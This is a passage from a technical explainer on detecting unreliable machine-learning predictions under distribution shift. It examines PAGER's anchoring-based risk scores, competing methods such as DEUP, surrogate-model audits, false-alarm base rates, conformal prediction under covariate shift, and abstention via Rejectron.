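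They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. The labels stayed the same, but it is unclear whether the images were out-of-support. The heaviest cloud covered the whole picture, so some of those images may not have contained enough information to determine the correct label.

Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, and almost every model became overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues counted the images that a model got wrong with more than 90% confidence and whose features the corruption had moved more than the median amount. These made up 9.9% of test images on average. The full share of confident errors was probably higher, because the count leaves out images whose features moved less.

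To test abstention, they withheld the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. The gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the corruption became more severe, and for a few encoders it turned slightly negative. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because withholding a tenth of the predictions can't help much when most of them are wrong. If all the withheld predictions were wrong, accuracy would rise from 84% to 93% on clean images, but only from 15% to 17% under the heaviest cloud.

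Confidence also became worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much the area under the risk-coverage curve exceeded that of a perfect ranking. This excess rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. At accuracy a, a random ranking has an excess area of −a ln a, which is about 0.15 at 84% accuracy and 0.28 at 15%. Confidence was therefore probably still somewhat better than random under the heaviest cloud, but much less useful than on clean images.

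Common remedies did not eliminate the overconfidence under cloud. Rescaling the logits to fit clean images left it almost unchanged, and ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but about tripled the error in the model's confidence on clean images.

The confident errors were more common with encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images (14%) than with those pretrained on ordinary photographs (6%). The satellite encoders' features also changed less when the images were corrupted, which may be why the classifier's confidence stayed high. This is only a correlation, and one encoder with similarly stable features was the least overconfident.

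### Which failures each score tends to miss

The table lists wrong predictions that a system would probably accept. For OOD inputs, every prediction counts as wrong.

| Score | ID inputs | OOS inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Rare cases that resemble another class, because the network is confident in the common answer | Inputs with strong evidence for a wrong class, because confidence can stay high outside the support | Aeroplanes with cat-like features, because the probabilities compare only the known classes |
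| Ensemble disagreement | Noisy or conflicting answers, because all members learn the same compromise | Hidden changes in the correct answer, because members may extrapolate alike | Inputs to which all members give the same label, because no member can refuse |
| Mahalanobis distance | Most ordinary errors, because the features can be close to a class average and the label still wrong | New subclasses or combinations whose distinguishing features the network discarded | Dogs among cats, because the features overlap, and subtler differences hidden by irrelevant variation |
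| Nearest-neighbour distance | Errors where classes overlap, because there are many close neighbours with different labels | Inputs with close neighbours but a different correct answer, because distance ignores the answer | Foreign inputs whose features fall among those of training examples |
| CANARY | Confident errors that look typical of the predicted class | Inputs that look typical of a wrong class, because neither confidence nor distance is unusual | Probably inputs that look typical of a known class, though Shin and Kim tested only images with a correct label |

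## Can two scores together sort inputs by risk?

CANARY adds a distance score to a classifier's confidence. A model that predicts a number has no class probabilities, so it needs another source of scores. Thiagarajan and colleagues argue that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for finding such a model's failures, so PAGER (Principled Analysis of Generalization Errors in Regressors) adds a *non-conformity score*, which measures how badly an input fits the relation between inputs and answers in the training data. Both scores come from a single network, which must be trained with a special method called *anchoring*.

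### Training on pairs

An anchored network receives each input x as a pair [r, x − r] and predicts the answer for x. During training, r is another training example picked at random, called the *anchor*. In the factory, a 4 cm part becomes [1, 3] with a 1 cm anchor and [5, −1] with a 5 cm anchor, and the correct output is 16 both times. The anchor keeps changing, so the network learns to give nearly the same answer with any anchor. The pair is twice as long as x, so the first layer needs more weights, but the rest of the network stays the same. Bilinear transduction uses similar pairs to extrapolate, and PAGER uses them to estimate how reliable a prediction is.

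For a new input x, the network F makes K predictions with K random anchors. Their mean is the final prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty:

μ(x) = (1/K) Σ F([rₖ, x − rₖ])

σ(x) = √( Σ (F([rₖ, x − rₖ]) − μ(x))² / (K − 1) )

Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering*. They first trained separate networks from the same starting weights, subtracting a different constant from all the inputs each time. Such a shift adds no information, but the networks' predictions still differed, especially in regions without training data. This happens partly because a very wide standard network's predictions depend on products of inputs, which a shift changes. For example, widths of 1 and 2 cm have a product of 2, but subtracting 4 from each changes the product to (−3) × (−2) = 6, although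 the widths are still 1 cm apart. An anchored network imitates this group of shifted networks in one training run. Its predictions vary less than the group's because it is trained to predict consistently across anchors. The researchers found that 10 to 20 anchors are usually enough.

The uncertainty is useful only if the trained network's predictions still vary slightly with the choice of anchor. The anchor r and the difference x − r add up to the input x, so a network could learn to add them and make the same prediction whatever the anchor. Its uncertainty would then be zero for every input, however unfamiliar. Huang, Wendt and colleagues (2025) point out this solution in *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning on nuclear binding energy*, and the training objective does not rule it out.

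### The test input as anchor

The non-conformity score swaps the two roles. The test input x becomes the anchor, and the network has to predict the answer for a training example r, which is already known. The score is the largest error:

Score 1(x) = max over r of |y_r − F([x, r − x])|

Here y_r is the known answer for r. In practice, a random batch of about 100 training examples is enough. The calculation needs no correct answer for x, so it works on unlabelled inputs.

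Take the part 2.5 cm wide, which lies in the gap in the factory's training data. Suppose that three anchors give predictions of 6.3, 6.5 and 6.7. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Now use the part as the anchor for three training widths:

| Training width | Pair | Known answer | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [2.5, −0.5] | 4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | [2.5, 0.5] | 9 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
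| 4 | [2.5, 1.5] | 16 | 12 | 4 |

Score 1 is 4. Uncertainty is low but non-conformity is not, so the second score provides a warning that the first does not.

However, the warning is indirect, because the network made the error of 4 on a training part, not on the new one. A hidden drop of 20 in the gap would make the prediction badly wrong without changing the training data, the network or either score. PAGER can therefore show that an input is unfamiliar to the network, but not what happens where there is no training data.

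Thiagarajan and colleagues also expect the non-conformity score to reveal in-distribution inputs whose neighbours have conflicting answers. This is doubtful for Score 1. In the alloy example, trying to recover the record of a 4 cm part gives an error of about 1.6 whichever familiar input serves as the anchor, because the records of the two alloys conflict. The conflict therefore sets a minimum for the score of a 1 cm part too, so the score doesn't single out the 4 cm parts.

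### Measuring how far the input has to move

Far from the training data, all the reverse predictions may be bad, which makes it hard for Score 1 to separate moderate risk from high risk. Score 2 instead measures how far x would have to move to become a good anchor. The program starts at x and repeatedly adjusts it to a nearby point x̄ that lowers

average over r of |y_r − F([x̄, r − x̄])| + λR(x̄)

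Score 2 is the distance between x and the final x̄. For example, if the search moved a 6 cm part and a 7 cm part back to 5 cm, their values for Score 2 would be 1 and 2, respectively.

Without the second term, the search could end at a meaningless input that happens to give the right answers. The penalty R discourages this with an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This autoencoder is anchored too. R is the sum of its error in reproducing x̄ with x as the anchor and its error in reproducing x with x̄ as the anchor. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

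The paper defines Score 2 in two ways that can give different scores. The formula uses a separate search for each training example and takes the largest distance, while the algorithm uses one search on the average error, as described above.

### From two scores to four risk levels

PAGER divides each score into three bins. "Low" means the lowest quarter of the test batch, "moderate" the middle half, and "high" the top quarter. A grid then assigns one of four risk levels:

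| | Low non-conformity | Moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | "ID" | "ID" | low risk |
| Moderate uncertainty | low risk | low risk | moderate risk |
| High uncertainty | moderate risk | moderate risk | high risk |

Uncertainty has more influence than non-conformity, which raises the risk by one level when it is high and otherwise has no effect. An input with low uncertainty never ranks above "low risk". If the 2.5 cm part has low uncertainty and high non-conformity for its batch, PAGER labels it "low risk", even if the response drops by 20 in the gap.

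This conflicts with the paper's main illustration, the test function with a drop between 2.25 and 3.01. Thiagarajan and colleagues describe inputs from 2.2 to 2.7 as having low uncertainty, and report that PAGER labels the region of large errors "moderate risk". Both statements fit the grid only if "low" means small in absolute terms, not in the lowest quarter of the batch. The training data may also have included part of the drop, because the drop continues beyond 2.7.

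The bins cause a bigger problem in use, because a quarter of every batch has high uncertainty by definition and the grid gives all of those inputs at least moderate risk. A batch of 1,000 ordinary parts, all well inside the training support, would therefore produce at least 250 warnings, and at least 250 inputs in a batch of 1,000 faulty sensor readings would count as "ID" or "low risk".

The share of inputs at each risk level may be fixed in advance. The paper calls its bins "conditional", which suggests that it bins the non-conformity scores separately within each level of uncertainty. If so, every batch would be 18.75% "ID", 43.75% low risk, 31.25% moderate risk and 6.25% high risk. The top two levels would together hold 37.5% of inputs, or 75 in a test with 200. This fits the results of such tests, where several of PAGER's false-alarm rates are 1.33%, 2.67%, 4% or 6.67%, which are 1,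 2, 3 and 5 inputs out of 75.

The levels therefore rank the inputs in a batch, but a user can't tell from them whether an error will exceed some tolerance. *Beyond the Norms* (2024), also on regression errors, instead calls a prediction unreliable when its error exceeds a specified limit. Thiagarajan and colleagues avoid such a limit because the acceptable error varies between uses, and they say that users can change the number of bins and the thresholds. If a system receives one input at a time, as in the simulations where LLNL plans to use PAGER, someone would have to set the thresholds beforehand, because there would be no batch to divide into quarters.

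### Why the levels are not the three kinds of input

An input can be in-distribution (ID), out-of-support (OOS) or out-of-distribution (OOD). The paper calls these three kinds "risk regimes", but it also uses that term for the four levels, one of which is also named "ID". An input's kind depends on the input space and the training support. Its level also depends on the network and the rest of the batch, so retraining the network on the same data from different starting weights could change the level without changing the kind.

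Thiagarajan and colleagues expect inputs of the same kind to fall at different levels of risk. An OOS input can be low risk if the network extrapolates well and moderate or high risk if it doesn't. They expect both OOS and OOD inputs at the highest level, but they also place some OOD inputs at moderate risk because a network might generalize to them. This makes little sense for an input that is OOD in the narrow sense and has no correct answer, because there is no error to keep small.

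In the factory, a 7 cm part and a sensor reading of −3 cm might both be labelled "high risk". An engineer could measure the part's response and add it to the training data, but for the −3 cm reading, they would need to repair the sensor. Checking whether the width is between 0 and 8 cm distinguishes the two cases, which the label alone doesn't do.

### The two competing methods

PAGER's experiments compare it mainly with DEUP and Data-SUITE. DEUP trains a second model to predict the first model's errors, as Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) explain in *DEUP*. It works in three steps:

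1. Run the trained model on held-out examples with known answers and record the loss on each.
2. Train a second model to predict that loss from the input.
3. Subtract an estimate of the noise, if there is one, to get the epistemic part.

For the ten-year-olds in the height example, the second model would ideally predict a squared error of 40. Subtracting the noise of 36 leaves 4. Without a noise estimate, DEUP uses the full 40.

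Unlike an ensemble, DEUP can learn about errors that all the ensemble's members share, as long as the held-out data contain such errors. But if all the held-out examples come from inside the training support, the second model also has to extrapolate to inputs outside it. Lahlou and colleagues also found that, when a system keeps collecting new data, the second model needed more than the input itself, such as the density of the training data near the input and the variance of the first model's predictions. PAGER's description of its DEUP baseline does not mention these extra features.

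Data-SUITE, the method of Seedat and colleagues, predicts a range for every feature of a record and looks for values outside it. Its non-conformity score is the difference between a feature's actual value and the value the method reconstructs from a compressed version of the record. Unlike PAGER's score, it does not use the answers. Data-SUITE targets unusual ID records, so a test with many OOS inputs puts it at a disadvantage.

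PAGER's results omit a more important competitor, deep ensembles. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes them as the de facto standard for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, although their advantage shrinks once developers calibrate the individual members. Thiagarajan and colleagues reported in 2022 that anchored uncertainty did better than existing methods, but that comparison did not use PAGER's risk levels or measures.

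### The experiments

The tests covered four functions of one variable, nine larger benchmarks with between 2 and 32,000 features, and three image tasks. The larger benchmarks included two mathematical functions (Camel and Levy), simulated robot arms, house prices, the control of an F-16's ailerons, and interactions between drugs and their targets. In the image tasks, networks predicted the angle of a chair, the number of cells in a picture, or the rotation of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

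The larger benchmarks used the "Gaps" and "Tails" splits, which withhold a range of answers from training and test on the full range. The image tasks had similar splits. For exact, continuous functions such as Camel and Levy, the test inputs with withheld answers are OOS, but for noisy data such as house prices, it is unclear how many are. Another benchmark, Skillcraft, had a real shift between groups of records, and it is unclear which kind of input that produced. Every test input had a correct answer, because the researchers needed one to calculate the error. The experiments therefore don't show how PAGER handles inputs with no correct answer, such as the −3 cm reading.

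The researchers used four measures, all of which are better when lower:

- *False negatives* are the percentage of inputs labelled "ID" or "low risk" whose true error is among the largest fifth in the test set.
- *False positives* are the percentage of inputs labelled "moderate risk" or "high risk" whose true error is among the smallest fifth.
- *Low-risk confusion* divides the 90th percentile of error at the "ID" level by the 10th percentile at the "low risk" level. A ratio below 1 would mean that the two levels barely overlap.
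- *High-risk confusion* is the same ratio for the "moderate risk" and "high risk" levels.

Random labels would give about 20% false negatives and 20% false positives. The false positive measure is lenient because it doesn't count false alarms about predictions with middling errors. If PAGER flags 37.5% of inputs, at least 17.5% of all inputs must be flagged despite lying outside the worst fifth, even with no false positives.

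The table shows six of the eighteen tests on the larger benchmarks, with Score 1 for PAGER. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and split | False negatives: DEUP | Data-SUITE | PAGER | False positives: DEUP | Data-SUITE | PAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, Gaps | 9.25 | 19.69 | 10.86 | 10.04 | 15.32 | 5.04 |
| Airfoil, Gaps | 8.81 | 5.95 | 0.75 | 6.24 | 6.35 | 3.56 |
| House prices, Gaps | 11.46 | 17.71 | 6.25 | 10.34 | 12.07 | 8.62 |
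| Puma robot arm, Tails | 16.82 | 22.38 | 8.78 | 14.67 | 26.67 | 13.33 |
| Ailerons, Tails | 18.37 | 17.58 | 9.59 | 12.01 | 12.00 | 0.80 |
| Drugs and targets, Tails | 19.23 | 20.06 | 6.67 | 17.34 | 14.07 | 9.09 |

PAGER usually did better than the other methods, which were hardly better than random on some benchmarks. But with a false negative rate of 6.67%, it still missed many failures. If it labelled 62.5% of inputs "ID" or "low risk", about 4.2 of every 100 inputs were missed failures. The worst fifth contains 20 of every 100 inputs, so PAGER missed about a fifth of them.

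The levels also overlapped in every test on the one-variable functions and the larger benchmarks. PAGER's lowest confusion ratio was 1.65, and many were above 10. On the Camel function with Gaps, for example, the 90th percentile of error at PAGER's "ID" level was 14 times the 10th percentile at its "low risk" level, and DEUP's ratio was 51. PAGER separated groups with different average risks much better than DEUP, but a single input's level is only a rough guide to its error.

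### Do both scores help?

The one-variable tests show the effect of each score. These are the false negatives, in percent:

| Function | DEUP | Uncertainty alone | Score 1 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² with a drop | 6.19 | 5.95 | 6.19 | 5.61 |
| A sine wave | 6.56 | 5.37 | 2.26 | 0.00 |
| A product of three waves | 27.13 | 11.80 | 8.84 | 2.40 |

Combining the scores helped a lot on the two wavy functions but made little difference on the function with the drop, which the paper uses to motivate the method. The gap there, between 5.95% and 5.61%, is less than one of the 200 test inputs.

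In an ablation on CIFAR-10 rotation, PAGER had 10.38% false negatives, compared with 13.45% for uncertainty alone and 13.24% for non-conformity alone. False positives fell more, from about 13% with either score alone to 5.05%. In the paper's calibration experiment, also on CIFAR-10 rotation, PAGER had 3.34% false negatives and 7.86% false positives. The two experiments may have used different splits or scores, so their results aren't directly comparable.

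Scores 1 and 2 had similar false-negative and false-positive rates. Score 2 usually gave less confusion between neighbouring levels, with a lower ratio in 28 of the 36 comparisons on the larger benchmarks. It also helped when the researchers blurred the rotated photographs or added artificial frost, and its advantage grew as the blur or frost became more severe. Those images still had a correct angle, but it is unclear how many were OOS.

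Score 2 is also much slower than Score 1, taking 40.9 seconds instead of 1.55 to process 1,000 inputs from the one-variable tests. The paper gives 18.2 seconds for DEUP and 29.8 for Data-SUITE, but these times seem to include training their extra models. Once trained, DEUP's second model needs only one pass per input, while Score 1 needs a pass for each of about 100 training examples. The times therefore don't show which method would be faster in a system that runs for months.

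Anchoring did not make the predictions worse. On the three image tasks, the R² for withheld answers was between 0.72 and 0.81 with anchoring and between 0.69 and 0.77 without it. Developers can keep an existing network and train only an anchored final part on its features. On CIFAR-10 rotation, this version performed about as well as a fully anchored network.

### How large is the improvement?

The paper states that PAGER reduces false negatives and false positives by more than 50% on the larger benchmarks. That is roughly true of the averages over all nine benchmarks. Compared with DEUP, Score 1 reduced average false negatives by 48% on Gaps and 61% on Tails, and average false positives by 51% and 59%. But the reduction exceeded 50% in only 19 of the 36 individual comparisons. For Puma with Tails, false positives fell by 9%. On Levy with Gaps, DEUP had fewer false negatives than PAGER did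 with either score.

The improvement also depends on how much labelled data a developer has. When the researchers gave both methods additional calibration data, the results were:

| Benchmark | Method | False negatives, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 rotation | DEUP | 14.90% → 4.64% | 15.22% → 6.08% |
| CIFAR-10 rotation | PAGER | 3.34% → 2.59% | 7.86% → 4.81% |
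| Drugs and targets | DEUP | 19.23% → 12.95% | 17.34% → 13.08% |
| Drugs and targets | PAGER | 6.67% → 3.88% | 9.09% → 4.27% |

PAGER's lead in false negatives shrank from 11.6 percentage points to 2.1 on CIFAR-10, and from 12.6 to 9.1 on the drug benchmark, where its lead in false positives grew slightly. PAGER is therefore most attractive when a developer has no labelled examples of the inputs expected in deployment. With such examples, DEUP can perform almost as well on some tasks, and it doesn't require changing how the main network is trained.

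### Later work on anchoring

No independent group appears to have repeated PAGER's experiments. The closest outside test comes from Huang and colleagues, physicists who also work at LLNL and who thanked two of PAGER's authors for discussions. They tested only the uncertainty score, not the reverse score or the grid. Their network predicted an atomic nucleus's binding energy from its numbers of protons and neutrons. They trained it on calculated energies for nuclei that physicists have measured, then tested it on about 7,300 OOS nuclei, which lay outside the measured region.

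They used all 2,789 training nuclei as anchors and compared the result with an ensemble of 2,789 separately trained networks. Close to the training data, the two methods gave similar uncertainties. Eight nuclei away, the ensemble's uncertainty was about three times as large, and far away it was larger by one or two orders of magnitude. Both uncertainties began to rise steeply at about the same distance. This agreement matters more for PAGER than the size of the uncertainties, because its grid uses only their ranking.

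Huang and colleagues consider the anchored uncertainty better, because some networks in the ensemble made absurd predictions far from the data. In the series of nuclei they plotted, a band of three standard deviations still contained the calculated energies. But the networks that made absurd predictions also fitted the training data well, so ruling those predictions out takes knowledge beyond the training data, such as physics. A narrow band on a less familiar problem might therefore be too optimistic.

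*Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extends anchoring and its uncertainty score to networks that process graphs. LLNL says PAGER can handle text, images, time series and graphs, but the published experiments cover only tables, functions and images. The anchoring software that LLNL released in October 2024, Narayanaswamy's *Anchoring*, is for image classification.

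Anchoring may also work less well with large training sets. *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) notes that 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, far more than a network can see in training. The network may then learn to ignore the anchor and predict from the difference alone. When the researchers varied the number of images available as anchors from 5 to 50,000, accuracy on corrupted photographs barely changed, so the network was making little use of the extra anchors. The photographs kept their correct labels, but it is unclear how many were OOS.

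Their remedy is to replace the anchor with zeros in some training steps and teach the network to give every class equal probability when this happens. With simple image augmentation, accuracy on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 34.0% with standard training, 34.4% with ordinary anchoring and 38.1% with the remedy. The experiments didn't measure PAGER's scores, and the remedy can't be applied directly to PAGER because a model that predicts a single number has no equivalent of equal class probabilities.

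## How should a deployed system respond to each kind of input?

A warning about a prediction is useful only if someone knows what to do next, and that depends on why the prediction is doubtful.

| Input | Usual problem | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| ID but ambiguous | Several answers fit | A second opinion, another measurement or a set of possible answers |
| ID, from a rare group | The model had few examples | A person's judgement now, and more examples of that group later |
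| OOS | The training data don't settle the answer | A slower method that doesn't rely on those data, or new labels |
| OOD | There is no correct answer | Refusal, and a check of the data source |

A further check helps only if it adds information, such as which alloy a part is made of. A prediction from another network trained on the same records probably adds none.

The system should first run the fastest check, such as whether a width is in the valid range, because no slower method can make a reading of −3 cm usable.

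Other faults are harder to see. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, people may be losing interest, or a failed join between database tables may have replaced some people's activity with zeros. The service may need to retrain the model in the first case and repair the join in the second. The false zeros may well look in-distribution, because some subscribers in the older data really were inactive.

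Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) without new labels. One method reweights old labelled data to match the new inputs, which assumes that people changed. Its average error was 0.01 when they had changed and 0.16 when the join had failed. Assuming that the score had stayed the same gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09, so reweighting based on the wrong diagnosis was worse than making no correction.

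### Falling back on a slower method

LLNL plans to use PAGER inside large physics simulations. A *surrogate*, a fast model trained to imitate a slow calculation, will replace the physics code at some time steps. If PAGER flags a step, the simulation will run the physics code for that step instead. This suits OOS inputs because the physics code doesn't depend on the surrogate's training data. Running the physics code wouldn't help if an earlier fault had produced a physically impossible state.

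The time the surrogate saves depends on how often the detector flags a step. Suppose the physics code takes 100 milliseconds per step and the surrogate takes 1, including its checks. If 1% of steps are flagged, the average is 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2 milliseconds, which is 50 times faster than the physics code alone. If 37.5% are flagged, as PAGER's published bins seem to imply, the average is 38.5 milliseconds and the simulation is only 2.6 times faster.

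Surrogates also help engineers search for new designs, such as catalysts, by scoring thousands of candidates so that only the best need a real test. Ma and Zhao (2026) show in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that good average accuracy is not enough for this, because a search picks the candidate with the highest score, which is often one the surrogate overrates. If 10,000 candidates are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by about 3.9 standard deviations of the error on average.

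Random checks can miss rare, large errors. Suppose a surrogate model's score is far too high for one candidate in 1,000. A check of 100 random candidates has a 90% chance of finding no such error. But a pool of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated candidate, which the surrogate may rank first.

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend an audit that imitates deployment. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to choose a winner, measures that winner and repeats. If 300 winners include no serious overestimate, the rate of such errors is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Checking whether the surrogate missed a much better candidate takes more work, and the work grows with the size of the pool.

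One study tested 432 trained surrogates on three design tasks for which every true answer was known. With 120 rounds of auditing, the rank correlation between the audit's result and the quality of the search was between 0.80 and 0.94. The correlation between R² and search quality was as low as 0.33. All the candidates were valid, so none were out-of-distribution in the narrow sense, but it is unclear how many were out-of-support. In a campaign of 100 designs, using an audited surrogate cut the number of real evaluations by a factor of 14, counting the evaluations used for training and auditing.

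The audit applies to one trained model and one source of candidates, so it must be redone when developers retrain the model or the candidates change. The new audit can't rely on the surrogate's predictions. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a search that treats predictions as measurements certifies the wrong candidate with probability 1. Their rule is that predictions may suggest what to try next, but only real evaluations may support a conclusion. LLNL's plan doesn't follow this rule, since the simulation uses the surrogate's output at every step without a flag. An audit of the plan could compare whole simulations with and without the surrogate, because an error at one step can change the inputs to the next.

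### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs lie outside the training support, and that a detector flags 95% of them and 5% of the rest. It raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900). Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. The share depends strongly on how common unfamiliar inputs are:

| Inputs outside the support, per 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
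|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in all three rows. On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 95% of its flags would be right, but that figure is little help in predicting how many would be right in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs.

The flags also miss most errors if most errors are on familiar inputs. If the model is wrong on 40% of the 100 OOS inputs and 2% of the other 9,900, it makes 238 errors, and only about 48 of them are on flagged inputs.

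Whether 590 flags are too many depends on how bad an accepted error is compared with the burden of a review. If an accepted error is as bad as 100 reviews, any prediction with more than a 1% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a detector's threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 80 of the 100 OOS inputs but reduces false alarms to 1%. For simplicity, assume that every missed OOS input causes an error and that reviewers always find the right answer.

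| Policy | Reviews | Missed inputs | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | fewer than 2.2 reviews |
| 80% caught, 1% false alarms | 179 | 20 | 2.2 to 27 reviews |
| 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 590 | 5 | 27 to 1,882 reviews |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | more than 1,882 reviews |

For example, moving from the second policy to the third adds 411 reviews and avoids 15 misses, or about 27 extra reviews per miss avoided. The move is worthwhile if one miss is worse than doing those 27 reviews. If a miss is much worse than that, a detector can be worth using even when 84% of its flags are false, provided that enough reviewers are available.

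### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

For an ambiguous input, a system can give several possible answers instead of one. *Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, determines the number of answers needed to include the correct one at a set rate, such as 90% of the time.

For bone age, a developer could compute the model's errors, called non-conformity scores, on 99 X-rays not used in training. If the 90th smallest error is 9 months, the system reports every new prediction with a margin of plus or minus 9 months. Similarly, a classifier might return "cat or dog" for a blurred photo.

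The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 99 old X-rays and the new one is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the intervals will be wider.

However, the 90% is an average over inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else. It meets the 90% target but is useless for the people who need a prediction. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the known result that guaranteeing 90% for each input requires intervals of infinite expected length if the inputs vary continuously and the method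 assumes nothing about the distribution. Developers can instead guarantee the rate for groups chosen in advance, such as boys and girls.

When the mix of inputs changes, exchangeability fails. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration error by the density ratio w at its input. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on unshifted data and 82.2% after a shift. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8%. They created the shift by resampling the test data, so it was in-support.

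Weighting makes the calibration data less informative. The factory's change in orders gave ratios of 1.8 and 0.2. With these ratios as the weights w, 100 calibration parts split evenly between wide and narrow have an effective sample size of about 61, by the common formula (Σw)²/Σw².

Outside the support, weighting fails completely. The method treats the new input's unknown error as infinitely large and gives it this share of the total weight:

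w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

If the share exceeds 10%, no finite interval can reach 90%. With 99 calibration inputs whose ratios add up to 99, this happens when w(x) exceeds 11. For a 7 cm part the ratio is infinite, so the interval would have to include every number. The theorem, as stated in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), excludes such cases by requiring the ratio to be finite everywhere.

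Developers usually have to estimate the ratio, and the estimate can be finite where the true ratio is infinite. The system then reports an interval that looks ordinary but has no guarantee. If half of the factory's new parts are 7 cm wide and none of their intervals contains the right answer, the share of all intervals that do falls from 90% to 45%. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* warns that conformal intervals do not control extrapolation beyond the calibration data.

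The loss can be large. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) evaluated five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Four met a 90% target on patients from the original dataset, but all five fell to between 20% and 25% on a different group of patients. It is unclear how many of these patients were OOS, and the relation between their measurements and the disease may also have differed.

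Collecting new labels is a more dependable remedy. Zhou and colleagues use some of the labels to train an *audit model*, which predicts whether the old model is right on a given input, and the rest to calibrate the sets of answers. If the audit model estimates a 60% chance that the old model is right on a yes-or-no question, the system will probably return both answers. The guaranteed rate is still an average, but it now applies to the new population.

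### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Conformal prediction always gives some set of answers, but a system can also be allowed to abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that such a system can have a guarantee even when the test inputs are completely different from the training inputs. The learner gets n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs, and the deployment inputs can come from any distribution. In a second version, an attacker can choose these inputs after seeing the classifier.

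The Rejectron algorithm first fits an ordinary classifier. It then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

In the factory, suppose a part passes inspection if its width lies in some unknown interval. All training parts between 3 and 5 cm passed and all those up to 2 cm failed, so the classifier learns the interval from 3 to 5. The interval from 3 to 8 fits the training data equally well, but it would pass 7 cm parts, which the classifier would fail. If a new batch contains many 7 cm parts, Rejectron therefore declines to classify them. It would decline to classify a large group of 2.5 cm parts for the same reason.

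The proof is short if the true rule belongs to the type considered. If the classifier were wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would agree with it on the training data but disagree on those inputs, so Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, which limits how often it rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong is at most 2ε, and the share of inputs from the *training* distribution that it rejects is at most ε, where

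ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. With δ at 5% and a million examples, ε is about 1.5%, so the error is at most 3.1%. With 10,000 examples, the limit on the error is 26%. For a rule type with a VC dimension of a million, even the limit on rejections stays above 100% until n exceeds about 150 million, so the theorem is of little use for large neural networks.

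The theorem doesn't limit how many of the new inputs the system rejects. If they are all OOS, the system may reject every one. For an in-support shift, the rejected share is at most ε times the largest density ratio. In the factory's shift to wide parts, with ε at 1.5%, this bound is less than 3%.

Rejectron needs the unlabelled batch. A spammer who finds one picture that a fixed filter gets wrong can send it a thousand times. Each copy looks acceptable alone, but Rejectron can detect the cluster in the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a simple variant on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. Most of the letters it rejected were capitals, which were out-of-support or out-of-distribution depending on whether the task includes capitals.

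The guarantee assumes that each input has a correct answer, which a reading of −3 cm does not, and that this answer stays the same between training and deployment. Noise weakens the guarantee. If even the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much smaller than √0.01, or 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against relying on abstention when training data leave out a group of people, because rejecting mostly that group can be harmful too.

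Later work puts a price on abstaining. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, prove a bound equal to the usual one for familiar inputs plus

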